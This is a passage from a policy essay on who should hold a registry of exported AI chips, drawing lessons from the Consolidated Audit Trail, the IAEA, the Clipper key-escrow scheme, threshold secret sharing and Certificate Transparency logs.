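Even a "yes" would count as data under Chinese law, so Lindmark would still need approval, though officials might grant it more readily than for a full list. BIS would also need some reason to trust whoever ran the Shanghai server. An international body could run it, if both governments trusted that body, or BIS could ask for inspections of a random sample of sites, which China would also have to agree to.

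Treaties can make disclosure lawful in both countries. The usual kind is a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case, and this often takes months. In the case of the three Chinese banks, the American judges accepted that a request to China would probably fail. These treaties are also a poor fit for monthly reports on chips that no one suspects were stolen.

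The SWIFT agreement shows that a purpose-built channel can be much faster. In the three years to November 2021, Europol took two days on average to check a request. Such a channel still requires political trust. In October 2013, after documents from Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had gained direct access to SWIFT's network, the European Parliament voted to suspend the agreement. The vote was not binding, and the European Commission kept the agreement after finding no evidence that the United States had broken it.

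The United States and China trust each other much less. The conflict over Lindmark's chips is best resolved before they leave the factory. BIS could make the licence conditional on written Chinese approval for monthly yes-or-no reports. If China refused, BIS could decide whether to allow the sale without the reports, and Lindmark would not have to choose which country's law to break.

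## Independent custodians: the Consolidated Audit Trail and the IAEA

With an independent custodian, companies would not have to give every record to BIS or trust Nvidia with their telemetry. CSET wants a certified third party to run the location servers for exported chips. But an independent body still has to obey court orders, as SWIFT had to obey the US Treasury's subpoenas. It also needs money, managers and information, and whoever provides them can gain influence over it. Two organisations that hold very sensitive data have faced this problem: the company that records American stock orders and the agency that holds governments' nuclear declarations.

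### A database that the exchanges own

In May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. Regulators then spent months piecing together what had happened from separate records. In 2012 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ordered the stock and options exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It tracks each order from when an investor places it until someone fills, changes or cancels it. The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the database was complete.

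According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a company called CAT LLC owns the database. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that polices brokers, own CAT LLC in equal shares. A FINRA subsidiary runs the system as a contractor, and regulatory staff at the SEC, FINRA and every exchange can search it. Brokers must report their orders and pay most of the cost, but they have only an advisory role in running the system.

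Under this arrangement the SEC does not hold the database, but the exchanges compete with each other, and each can search records of trading on its rivals. If a chip registry worked this way, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would own it jointly, and each company's compliance staff could look up the others' chips. The rules prohibit an exchange from using the data commercially, except for data it reported itself, and require barriers between regulatory staff and everyone else. Exchanges can also download data to their own systems, where their security policies need only be "comparable" to the central database's, so a thief might find some of the same records in a less secure place.

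### Removing investors' names

The original plan required the CAT to hold the name, address, birth date, social security number and account numbers of every individual who traded. This would have helped investigators spot one person trading through several brokers. The American Securities Association, a trade group for regional financial firms, argued that collecting these details from people not suspected of wrongdoing violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. Critics also feared that hackers would steal the data.

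The SEC removed customers' personal details from the Consolidated Audit Trail in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it exempted them from collecting Americans' names, addresses and birth years. An order of January 2026 made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and required the exchanges to delete the names, addresses and birth dates they already had. CAT LLC expected the change to save $7 million to $9 million a year.

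Investigators can still follow a customer, because the CAT gives each customer a code number that stays the same at every broker. If someone buys shares through three brokers just before a merger, an SEC analyst can see that the purchases have the same code and ask the brokers for the customer's name. Brokers generally have ten business days to answer, so the analyst loses some time, but a hacker who copied the database would no longer get a directory of American investors.

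A chip registry could also use code numbers, but with only 400 owners, the size of a holding would often reveal its owner. The codes would work better for a small company with 50 chips in a shared building.

### Who decides and who pays

The SEC estimated in 2016 that running the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was about $249 million, more than four times that estimate. They cut it to $228 million that May and $188 million in November, according to the SEC's 2026 order on cost savings, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment*. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

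Much of the overrun came from growth in trading. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If the two counts are comparable, the CAT cost less per record than the SEC had expected. The later cost cuts show that the system was also storing and processing more than it needed to. Most of the savings came from relaxing requirements, such as how quickly the CAT had to link related orders and how long it had to keep some data in fast storage.

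The organizations that could have made these savings earlier had too little reason to do so. The SEC set the requirements but did not pay for them. The exchanges approved the budgets but could charge brokers for most of the cost, and they needed the SEC's permission to make the larger cuts. The brokers had the most reason to object but had no vote, and they did not support every saving. CAT LLC drew up a plan to save $70 million to $90 million a year, then submitted a smaller one after industry groups warned that parts of the first would raise brokers' own costs.

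Voting power is also uneven among the exchanges' owners, because each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs CAT LLC, even if the same parent company owns several. FINRA complains that four groups of exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes, which is enough for the two-thirds majority that important decisions require. With one vote per group, those four would have four of ten votes.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 order on funding the CAT. The order charged a third of the cost to the exchanges and FINRA, a third to buyers' brokers and a third to sellers' brokers. The court found that the SEC had not explained why exchanges could pass their third on to brokers, who might then pay for everything, and had ignored the CAT's actual costs in its economic analysis. It did not object to the three-way split itself.

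The court delayed the effect of its ruling, but in November 2025 CAT LLC stopped sending brokers monthly invoices and began drawing on its reserve. It warned the SEC that nobody should assume the exchanges would lend it money, and that its future was in serious doubt. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), a separate funding order issued in March, restored the three-way split but barred new fees that directly pass the exchanges' share on to brokers. CAT LLC must stop billing brokers after 31 March 2028 unless the SEC acts again. The American Securities Association has challenged this order in court.

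### Who pays for a breach

In December 2020 the exchanges proposed contracts that would have capped the liability of CAT LLC and its owners to any broker at no more than $500 a year. Brokers objected that they would have to send in their customers' data and then bear the losses if CAT LLC failed to protect it. The SEC rejected the cap in October 2021.

Brokers can therefore sue, but they might not recover much. American courts often give exchanges immunity for their regulatory work, and CAT LLC has few assets besides the fees it collects. How much brokers could recover is untested, because no major breach of the CAT has become public. Investors whose orders are in the database have no contract with CAT LLC, so they would probably find it even harder to recover their losses.

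### The SEC's plan to take over

SEC chairman Paul Atkins raised the idea of direct SEC control of the CAT in an August letter (Law360, *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*). On 20 November 2026 the SEC formally proposed rescinding the rule that created the CAT (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The table compares the current system with the proposal, as Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes it.

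| | Current system | SEC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The exchanges and FINRA, through CAT LLC | SEC |
| Operator | A FINRA subsidiary | SEC, possibly through another body |
| Who approves the budget | The exchanges and FINRA, under a spending cap | Congress |
| Who pays | The exchanges, FINRA and brokers | Congress |

The industry would probably still bear the cost, because the law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on exchanges, which pass them on. But Congress would decide the amount. Several exchanges, FINRA and the trading firm Citadel Securities supported funding from Congress. SIFMA, the main trade group for large brokers, went further and urged the SEC to take direct control, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*.

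Much of the industry would rather have its regulator hold the data than keep a custodian the industry owns. The main reason seems to be cost, and brokers had more to gain than exchanges because they were paying without a vote. Removing the names probably also made government custody easier to accept.

The takeover would bring back the risks of storing the data with the government. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and traders used unpublished results from it to make at least $4.1 million. In April 2026 the SEC asked the public how to stop someone at the SEC or an exchange from using the CAT to target people out of political or personal hostility. Suing after a breach could also become harder, because the federal government is immune from many claims. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027.

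### The nuclear agency's files

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments send it inventories of their uranium and plutonium and the designs of their nuclear facilities, and its inspectors compare these with what they find on site. The agency therefore holds information that could help someone spy on a nuclear programme, steal material or bomb a facility.

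The IAEA's model agreement with governments, from the early 1970s, forbids the agency to publish this information or pass it to other countries, except to give its governing board what it needs. Within the agency, only staff who need a file for their work may see it, and they must keep its contents secret even after they leave. The agency can dismiss staff who leak but cannot imprison them. Staff have legal immunity for their official work, so a national court might need the agency to waive that immunity before trying a leaker.

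The agreement also lets a government keep especially sensitive designs at home and show them to inspectors there, as long as the inspectors can return to look again. Someone who hacks the agency's network therefore cannot steal drawings that stayed in Japan. A chip registry could copy this protection by letting Lindmark keep its floor plans and detailed telemetry in Luleå. The registry would store only the number of chips and a hash of the files, and inspectors could check the files against the hash on a later visit.

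The IAEA depends on the governments it serves. The United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget, and some governments also fund particular projects or lend it experts at their own expense. Its board of 35 member states chooses the director general with the approval of the wider membership. A country can also refuse particular inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several experienced inspectors, about a third of the agency's core group there.

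The IAEA has no spies, so it relies partly on governments' intelligence to find undeclared sites. In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse in Tehran that it said had held nuclear material. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found traces of processed uranium. But the tip came from Iran's main enemy, which had its own reasons for choosing what to share. The agency had to check the information itself, and Iran had reason to wonder whether Israel was getting anything in return.

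### Iran's accusation in 2025

In June 2025 Iran said it had obtained a large set of secret Israeli documents. Media close to the government reported that the documents showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, some of whom were later killed. Iranian officials also accused the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, of working with Israel. On 13 June, a day after the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed several more scientists.

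Grossi denied that the agency had helped Israel. He said that nobody could believe an IAEA report had caused the war, and that the report contained little that was new. Outsiders have not authenticated the documents Iran cited. Israel could also have learned the scientists' names from its own spies, from published papers or from the nuclear archive its agents stole from Tehran in 2018.

The agency had itself reported a few weeks earlier that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. Grossi said that this had happened some years before and called it bad. The public evidence that Iran obtained the agency's secrets is therefore better than the evidence that Israel obtained Iran's secrets from the agency.

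The agency still lost its access. Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, the law took effect on 2 July, and the inspectors left the country within days. An accusation can therefore damage a custodian almost as much as a proven leak, especially if the custodian cannot show who has read its files. Access logs would help only if someone the accuser trusts could inspect them.

Iran also had some reason for its suspicion. In 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover among the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. Governments had lent the inspection body much of its staff and paid their salaries. The UN's next inspection body for Iraq employed its inspectors directly.

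A chip registry could also plant a few invented chips in its records, with different ones in each copy it gave out. If a serial number found only in one country's copy turned up on a smuggler's papers, the custodian would know to investigate that copy first. The custodian could also use the planted entries to answer a false accusation, though a careful thief might avoid using them.

### What the international proposals say about custody

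*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* takes as models the IAEA and the OPCW, which checks compliance with the ban on chemical weapons. Besides the central registry, its plan would track key components and customers along the whole supply chain. It separates writing rules, enforcing them and checking compliance, and compares compliance checks to a tax audit. The custodian's files would therefore be useful for inspections long after a sale.

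*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves more of the data with the companies. A data centre would keep its own records of what its chips had done, and inspectors would check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a prohibited training run. If Lindmark's 20,000 chips could supply 43.2 million chip-hours in 90 days and Lindmark could account for 42 million, the inspectors would have to judge whether the remaining 1.2 million were enough for such a run.

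A verifier would test the accounts by rerunning some of the declared jobs in a data centre that all sides trusted. That data centre would need the code and data for those jobs, which could be worth far more than the registry. Its operator would briefly become a custodian too and need the same protection from governments and rivals.

Belfield's IAEA for AI would get data-centre figures only in aggregate, which limits what it could leak. But the IAEA's record with nuclear material can't be applied directly to any of these designs, because governments own or closely supervise most nuclear facilities and report on them to the IAEA, whereas private companies own most AI chips. If these companies reported through their governments, as nuclear operators do, the Swedish government would see Lindmark's records before the international body did. If they reported directly, the body would need some other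 way to punish a company that lied.

### When the watched party pays

A custodian or auditor becomes captured when it starts to serve the people it is supposed to watch, which can happen without a bribe. An auditor that depends on a company's fees knows that it could lose the next contract if it writes a harsh report, and that a competitor may offer to write a gentler one. The pressure is greater when one client provides most of the auditor's income, or when staff hope to work for the client later.

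All these problems were present when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron chose Andersen and in 2000 paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Several of Enron's finance staff, including its chief accounting officer, had come from Andersen. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence that payment and appointment matter. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, divided 473 plants at random into two groups for two years. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other group had a different system:

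1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers measured pollution again at a random sample of plants, soon after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The engineers also checked plants in the control group. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors had invented or adjusted them.

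Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly when the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, probably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

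The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might achieve little if nobody repeated the measurements. Counting chips is easier than measuring smoke, but Lindmark could still hide a missing rack of chips from an auditor who didn't want to notice it.

### Terms for a compute custodian

If an independent body kept the registry of 3 million chips, storage would cost very little. In 2024 the CAT paid $135 million in cloud fees for 154 trillion events, or less than a dollar per million events. At that rate, the registry's 3.3 billion location results a year would cost about $3,000. Security staff, inspectors and lawyers would cost far more. If the whole budget were $30 million a year, an annual fee of $10 per chip would cover it, and Lindmark would pay $200,000 a year for the 20,000 chips at Luleå.

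The law should fix the custodian's fee, so that no company can threaten to withhold it. Charging chip owners would also be safer than charging chipmakers, because if Nvidia had made 90% of the chips, it would provide $27 million of the $30 million. The largest cloud companies would still pay a lot, but a compulsory fee would limit their influence. The custodian should also keep a year's spending in reserve, because it may have to go many months without fees. CAT LLC stopped invoicing in November 2025, and FINRA (2026) proposed new broker fees only from May 2026.

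The custodian could have an eleven-member board, with five members from governments, four from companies and two independent security experts, so that neither governments nor companies have a majority. Each country or group of related companies should have at most one member, to avoid the voting blocs that FINRA complains about. The director should serve a single six-year term, so that they don't have to please the board to be reappointed. The custodian should employ its staff directly and pay them to wait a year before joining BIS, a chipmaker or a cloud company. BIS should have to give reasons that a court can review before it cancels the custodian's certificate. Otherwise, it could control the custodian without a seat on the board.

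Lindmark should not choose the auditor who counts its chips. The custodian would draw an audit firm at random and pay it from the common fund, and a second team would recount the chips at one site in ten. A firm that reported 20,000 chips where the second team found 18,500 would lose future work unless it could explain the difference. The custodian needs audits too, but its managers should not pick the auditor. The board could draw one at random, and that auditor should check the access logs and publish its main findings.

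Companies cannot refuse to send their records, so they should not have to prove exactly what a breach cost them to be compensated. The law could set compensation at $100 for each chip whose record leaked through the custodian's negligence. Lindmark would receive $2 million if the records of its chips at Luleå leaked. A leak of the whole registry would cost the custodian $300 million, or ten years of its income, so it would need insurance. The governments that required the reports should cover whatever the insurance did not, which would give them a financial reason to insist on good security and to collect only the data they need.

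The exchanges chose Thesys to build the CAT in 2017 and replaced it with FINRA two years later, after it had missed deadlines but before the system held most of its data. Replacing a chip custodian that already held most of its data would be harder, so its contract should last about five years and require a common data format and a yearly rehearsal of the handover. After a handover, an auditor should confirm that the old custodian has deleted its copies. The law should also say that the custodian does not own the records, so that it cannot sell the registry to pay its debts if it goes bankrupt. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale.

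## The Clipper chip: custody split between escrow agents

An independent custodian that can read a whole chip registry can also leak it or hand it to a court. Split custody avoids this by letting no single organisation read the records. In the 1990s the US government tried it with the keys to encrypted telephones, under the name key escrow. Escrow means leaving something with a third party who releases it only when a stated condition is met. Two agencies each stored part of every key, to be released only for a lawful wiretap.

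### A key in two halves

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary telephones. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement encryption chip, called Clipper, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011). AT&T switched to Clipper, and the government agreed to buy a significant number of the new devices for over $1,000 each. The Clinton administration announced the plan in April 1993. Companies did not have to use Clipper, but they needed an arms licence to export other strong encryption. They could sell Clipper products to most foreign buyers after an initial review.

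Each chip had its own secret key of 80 bits, or binary digits. The government split this key with an operation called exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. With an 8-bit key, it works like this:

| Number | Bits |
|---|---|
| Chip's key | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| First half, chosen at random | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 |
| Second half (key XOR first half) | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 |

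Applying XOR to the two halves gives back the key. A thief with only one half learns nothing about the key, because every possible key fits some value of the other half. If the government had cut the 80-bit key into two 40-bit pieces, a thief with one piece would have had only 40 bits left to guess, about a trillion possibilities instead of a trillion trillion.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stored one half of each key, and a Treasury office stored the other. Denning, who had reviewed the system as an outside expert, and Smid, who managed it at NIST, describe the precautions in *Key Escrowing Today* (1994). Officers from both agencies had to be in the secure room where staff programmed the chips, and if either agency's officer stepped out, everyone left. Each agency kept four copies of its halves on floppy disks, in safes that took two people to open.

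### From a wiretap to a readable call

1. Two Clipper phones agree on a new session key, which encrypts that call only.
2. Each chip sends a 128-bit "law enforcement access field" along with the call. The field contains the session key, encrypted with the chip's own key, as well as the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short value for detecting changes. A "family key" that all the chips share encrypts the whole field.
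3. Police with legal authority tap the line. Their decryption machine uses the family key to open the field and read the serial number.
4. The police send the serial number to both agencies with a certificate stating that the wiretap is lawful. A government lawyer confirms this.
5. Officers from both agencies bring their halves to the police on disk. The machine combines them into the chip's key and uses it to recover the session key and decrypt the call.
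6. When the legal authority expires, the police erase the chip's key from the machine, and the agencies receive confirmation.

The two halves of each key were together when they were created and again when the police used them. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) required the halves to be generated independently, but in the system Denning and Smid describe, one workstation produced both, using random numbers from the two agencies. Anyone who had tampered with that workstation could have copied the keys before the agencies locked up their halves. The police's machine later recombined the halves into a key that could open every call made with that chip, including calls the police had already recorded.

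The agencies also didn't decide independently. The Attorney General's procedures required both to release their halves of the key when they received a proper certificate, so a convincing forgery would have fooled both.

### Blaze's forged fields

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested how the chips made users send a genuine access field. The NSA had given him a card that used the same escrow system for email and other data. A receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field, but it didn't have the sender's chip key, so it could not check most of the field's contents and relied on the checksum.

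A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so Blaze found that a user could test made-up fields on a card until one passed, then send it with the message. The receiver's chip would accept it, and both people would have the NSA's strong encryption, but police who opened the field would find a useless serial number and session key.

Denning and Smid put the average search at about 42 minutes. At the same speed, a search against a 32-bit checksum would have taken more than five years, but the field's other contents filled 112 of its 128 bits, leaving only 16 for the checksum.

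NIST (1994) replied that the government had met its basic design objective. Denning and Smid argued that the attack was too slow for a phone call and that AT&T's phone gave users no way to test fields. They added that the finished cards could lock after too many failures. This was a reasonable defence of the telephones, but someone sending an email could easily wait 42 minutes if the card had no such lock.

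Blaze's attack worked because users could put junk in the field, so it did not require stealing a key from either agency. An encrypted chip registry could have the same problem, because custodians can't tell whether an entry is true if they can't read it. They could decrypt a random 1% of entries and send auditors to check them. A company that had faked 500 entries would have a 99% chance of having at least one picked. Companies should also have to file a commitment for each entry, a short cryptographic value that fixes its content, so that they can't swap the entry after learning that auditors are coming.

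### Why few people wanted it

Blaze thinks key escrow would probably have failed even without the flaw he found, partly because the NSA kept the cipher secret to stop anyone building a compatible product without the escrow feature. The government let a few outside experts examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk that it had a hidden weakness, but others had to take their word for it. NIST (1994) reported that, in public comments on its proposal, three industry organisations and 164 individuals said they lacked the information to comment fully. A member of NIST's advisory board called the proposal "content-free".

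Both escrow agents also belonged to the executive branch and ultimately answered to the president. NIST, one of the two, is part of the Commerce Department, as BIS is. The Attorney General wrote the rules for releasing keys, the Justice Department was to audit the releases, and the department's own FBI was the first user. *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems* includes a later design in which users chose commercial escrow agents. That would have loosened the government's control, but agents that depended on fees could have been captured by the customers who paid them.

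Foreign buyers had little reason to want a phone whose calls American officials could decrypt, and by 1997 they could choose from more than 800 encryption products worldwide. American demand was weak too. Only AT&T ever made a full Clipper product, and Clipper required special hardware just as encryption software was becoming almost free. Criminals could use other encryption. The government proposed revised schemes for several years, but gave up around 2000 and relaxed its export rules.

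### The expert reports of 1997 and 2015

The revised schemes relied on escrow agents in many countries and covered stored files as well as calls. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), eleven cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, concluded that any such system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than ordinary encryption. Such a system would add a way to read the data that users could not control, and its stores of keys would attract thieves.

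Much of the report's argument was about speed and scale. US rules gave escrow agents two hours to answer a request, at any time of day, and more than 17,000 American law enforcement agencies might send one. Agents would have little time to check whether a request was genuine. The report estimated that splitting each key in two would at least double the agents' costs. Agents would also have to protect the keys for years, during which an agent might go bankrupt or be bought by a customer's competitor.

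In a second edition, Abelson and colleagues (1998) wrote that nobody had published a substantive technical reply. Some critics pointed out that companies were already developing key recovery products. The researchers answered that these were mostly for narrow uses, such as a business recovering its own files, and did not provide the fast, secret access that governments wanted.

The debate over key escrow resumed after Apple and others strengthened encryption on phones and messages. In April 2015 NSA director Michael Rogers proposed a "front door" with "multiple locks", meaning a master key divided among several agencies (The Register, *Back doors are a bad idea, give us a FRONT door key*, 2015).

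Most of the same researchers responded in July 2015 with *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They wrote that engineers would normally split such a valuable key or keep it offline, but the police's demand for rapid access made both impractical. Escrow would also undermine forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each session's key after use so that a later theft cannot expose old messages. They also asked which country would hold the keys to messages between the United States and China.

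Two days later Deputy Attorney General Sally Yates told the Senate that encryption nobody could open was a serious national security problem. She had not ruled out a law requiring companies to keep a key, but preferred to work with each company separately, according to *US warns encryption hampering anti-terror fight* (2015). The government was therefore now asking vendors to hold the keys. Rogers later conceded that hackers might obtain keys stored under his plan (The Christian Science Monitor, *NSA chief admits risk in decrypting smartphone data*).

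The researchers had the stronger technical case, but they did not try to measure how much escrow would help the police. Blaze noted that investigators had encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it had never kept them from the evidence. Those figures predate the phones and messaging apps that worried Yates, so they don't show how much evidence the police were losing by 2015.

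### What carries over to compute records

Clipper gave the government access to conversations that otherwise only the callers could hear. A chip registry is different because the government creates it in order to consult it. Encrypting the registry and splitting the key would let fewer people read it. This would not sacrifice forward secrecy, since a registry has to keep its records anyway. Abelson and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that many companies already escrowed the keys to employees' laptops, and that this worked tolerably well within one jurisdiction.

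Speed also matters less. BIS could often wait several days for a full list of one company's chips, so custodians could keep their parts of the key offline and check each request. For urgent customs checks, a separate index could show only whether each serial number was cleared for export.

Clipper's problem with foreign buyers carries over to compute monitoring, because a company in the Gulf would gain little from a key split between two American agencies. Nvidia's comparison of chip controls with Clipper would be much fairer if a government demanded a key to the data inside working chips. An AI company would then have the same worry as Clipper's users, that someone who stole the key could read its work.

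### Any two of three

If either Clipper agency had lost every copy of its half of a key, the whole key would have been lost. Making more copies reduced that risk but gave thieves more chances to steal one. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir had published a better method, now called threshold secret sharing, which splits a key among several custodians so that any group of a chosen size can recover it without the others.

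In one version, any two of three custodians can recover the secret. This example uses small numbers on an imaginary 13-hour clock, which runs from 0 to 12 and then starts again, so 15 becomes 2. Suppose the secret is 7.

1. A computer picks a random number, such as 4.
2. It adds 4 to the secret once for the first custodian, twice for the second and three times for the third. Their shares are 11, 2 (from 15) and 6 (from 19).
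3. To recover the secret, the first and second custodians compare shares. Going from 11 to 2 on the clock takes four steps, so the random number was 4. Four steps back from 11 is 7.

The first and third custodians can do the same. Going from 11 to 6 takes eight steps, so going from one custodian to the next takes four. But the first custodian alone cannot rule out any secret. For example, its share would also be 11 if the secret were 2 and the random number 9.

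A real system would use a much bigger clock, with a prime number of hours. The secret would be the key that encrypts the registry, so each custodian would store only a few dozen bytes.

Suppose each custodian has a 5% chance each year of a compromise that exposes its share, and that these events are independent. The chance that exactly two are compromised in a year is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%, because there are three possible pairs. The chance that all three are compromised is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Adding these gives a thief a 0.725% chance each year of getting enough shares, about a seventh of the risk with one custodian.

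If each custodian also has a 2% yearly chance of losing its share, the chance that at least two lose theirs is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. The table compares this with other arrangements.

| Who must cooperate | Yearly chance that a thief can recover the key | Yearly chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 2% |
| Both of two, as with Clipper | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| Any two of three | 0.725% | 0.12% |
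| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.008% |

The Clipper arrangement protects against theft better than a two-of-three split, but it is much worse at protecting against loss. A three-of-five split protects against theft and loss better than either, but it requires funding and vetting two more organisations than two-of-three, and each search needs a third approval.

The yearly figures assume that a stolen share becomes useless at the end of the year. If the custodians never changed their shares, a thief could steal one in 2027 and another in 2031. Over ten years, each custodian would have a 40% chance of being compromised at least once, and the thief would have a 35% chance of getting two shares. That is only slightly lower than the risk with a single custodian.

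The custodians can prevent this by replacing their shares every year without changing the secret. In the example, they could raise the random number from 4 to 7, which would change the shares to 1, 8 and 2. An old share of 11 combined with a new share of 8 would give 1, the wrong secret. If the custodians also destroyed their old shares, the thief's ten-year chance would fall to about 7%.

### When custodians fail together

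These calculations assume that the custodians fail independently. Suppose all three run the same software, and each year there is a 2% chance of a flaw that exposes every share at once. This raises the thief's yearly chance of success from 0.725% to about 2.7%. Sharing a cloud company would create a similar risk, since a break-in like Storm-0558's at Microsoft could reach all three custodians. They should use different software, hosting and administrators, even though this costs more.

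Custodians whose computers are completely separate can still be subject to the same courts. In a two-of-three arrangement, if two custodians are in the United States, American courts can order both to produce their shares, and those two shares are enough wherever the third is held. The arrangement therefore needs custodians in three jurisdictions, and none of them should have a parent company that another country's courts can order to retrieve its share.

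Political pressure is harder to quantify because a government chooses when to apply it. A president could have ordered both agencies to hand over Clipper keys. A large country could also pressure custodians abroad, for example by threatening to cut off their funding or their access to its banks. If two custodians gave in, the custody agreement would not protect the records. Requiring three of five custodians to agree would force the government to win over one more, but this would help only if the five did not all depend on the same country.

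Using independent custodians has a drawback when governments disagree. If an American, a Chinese and a Swiss custodian each held a share, the American and Swiss custodians could open the registry without China's consent. China might insist that all three agree, so any of them could block a search. With the same 2% risk for each custodian, the yearly chance of losing the key would also rise to almost 6%.

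### After the custodians combine their shares

Splitting the key protects the records only until someone puts it back together. If one key encrypts the whole registry, a search for 400 smuggled chips would put the key to all 3 million entries on one machine. Whoever controlled that machine could copy the key and then decrypt any entry without the custodians. The 1997 report warned that both the assembled key and the system for assembling it would be new weak points.

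One remedy is to encrypt each entry with its own key, so that the custodians could release the keys to 400 entries and no others. Each custodian would need only about 100 megabytes to store its share of every key. In a more advanced method, called threshold decryption, each custodian uses its share to do part of the decryption, and nobody assembles the key. In either case BIS could still copy the 400 entries it received, so it would need the same logs and limits on copying as the users of any other custodian.

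BIS also needs a way to find the right entries. Customs papers may list the serial numbers in a shipment, but finding everything one company owns requires an index of owners. If BIS could read that index freely, it would know much of what the custodians were protecting. The index therefore needs to be encrypted too, and the custodians need to look up the owner on BIS's behalf.

The custodians can answer some questions without opening any entry. Suppose one company has 7 racks of chips and another has 3. The custodians already hold 11, 2 and 6 as shares of the first number. With a random number of 5, the shares of the second are 8, 0 and 5. Each custodian adds its two shares, which gives 6, 2 and 11 on the 13-hour clock. Any two of these sums reveal the total, 10, but not how many racks each company has.

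With hundreds of companies, custodians could report a country's total this way without revealing any one company's figure. But BIS could ask for Sweden's total twice, once with Lindmark Cloud and once without, and subtract to find Lindmark's figure. To prevent this, the custodians would have to record earlier requests and refuse the second one.

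## Certificate Transparency: public logs that cannot be silently altered

Splitting a key limits who can read a registry, but it doesn't show whether someone has rewritten the entries. The web had a similar problem with certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities by issuing certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to a particular site. A browser checks Google's certificate to make sure it has reached Google and not an impostor.

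In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that browsers worldwide trusted. *Black Tulip* (2012), a report by the security company Fox-IT for the Dutch government, dates the break-in to 17 June and the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the damage. But it had missed one for Google's sites. Attackers used that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran, before its contents appeared online on 28 August.

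Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with the logs, so other false certificates could be missing from them. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it went bankrupt that September.

Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can read:

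1. An authority sends each new certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
3. Major browsers reject a certificate that doesn't have enough of these timestamps.
4. Google, or anyone else, searches the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

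The logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, but they make it hard to use one secretly. If such logs had existed in 2011, Google could have found the false certificate in about a day.

### A tree with eight entries

Operators can add entries to these logs but can't change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. The logs achieve this with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For eight entries, A to H, the tree looks like this:

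```
                   root
             /              \
         ABCD                EFGH
        /    \              /    \
      AB      CD          EF      GH
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
    A    B  C    D      E    F  G    H
```

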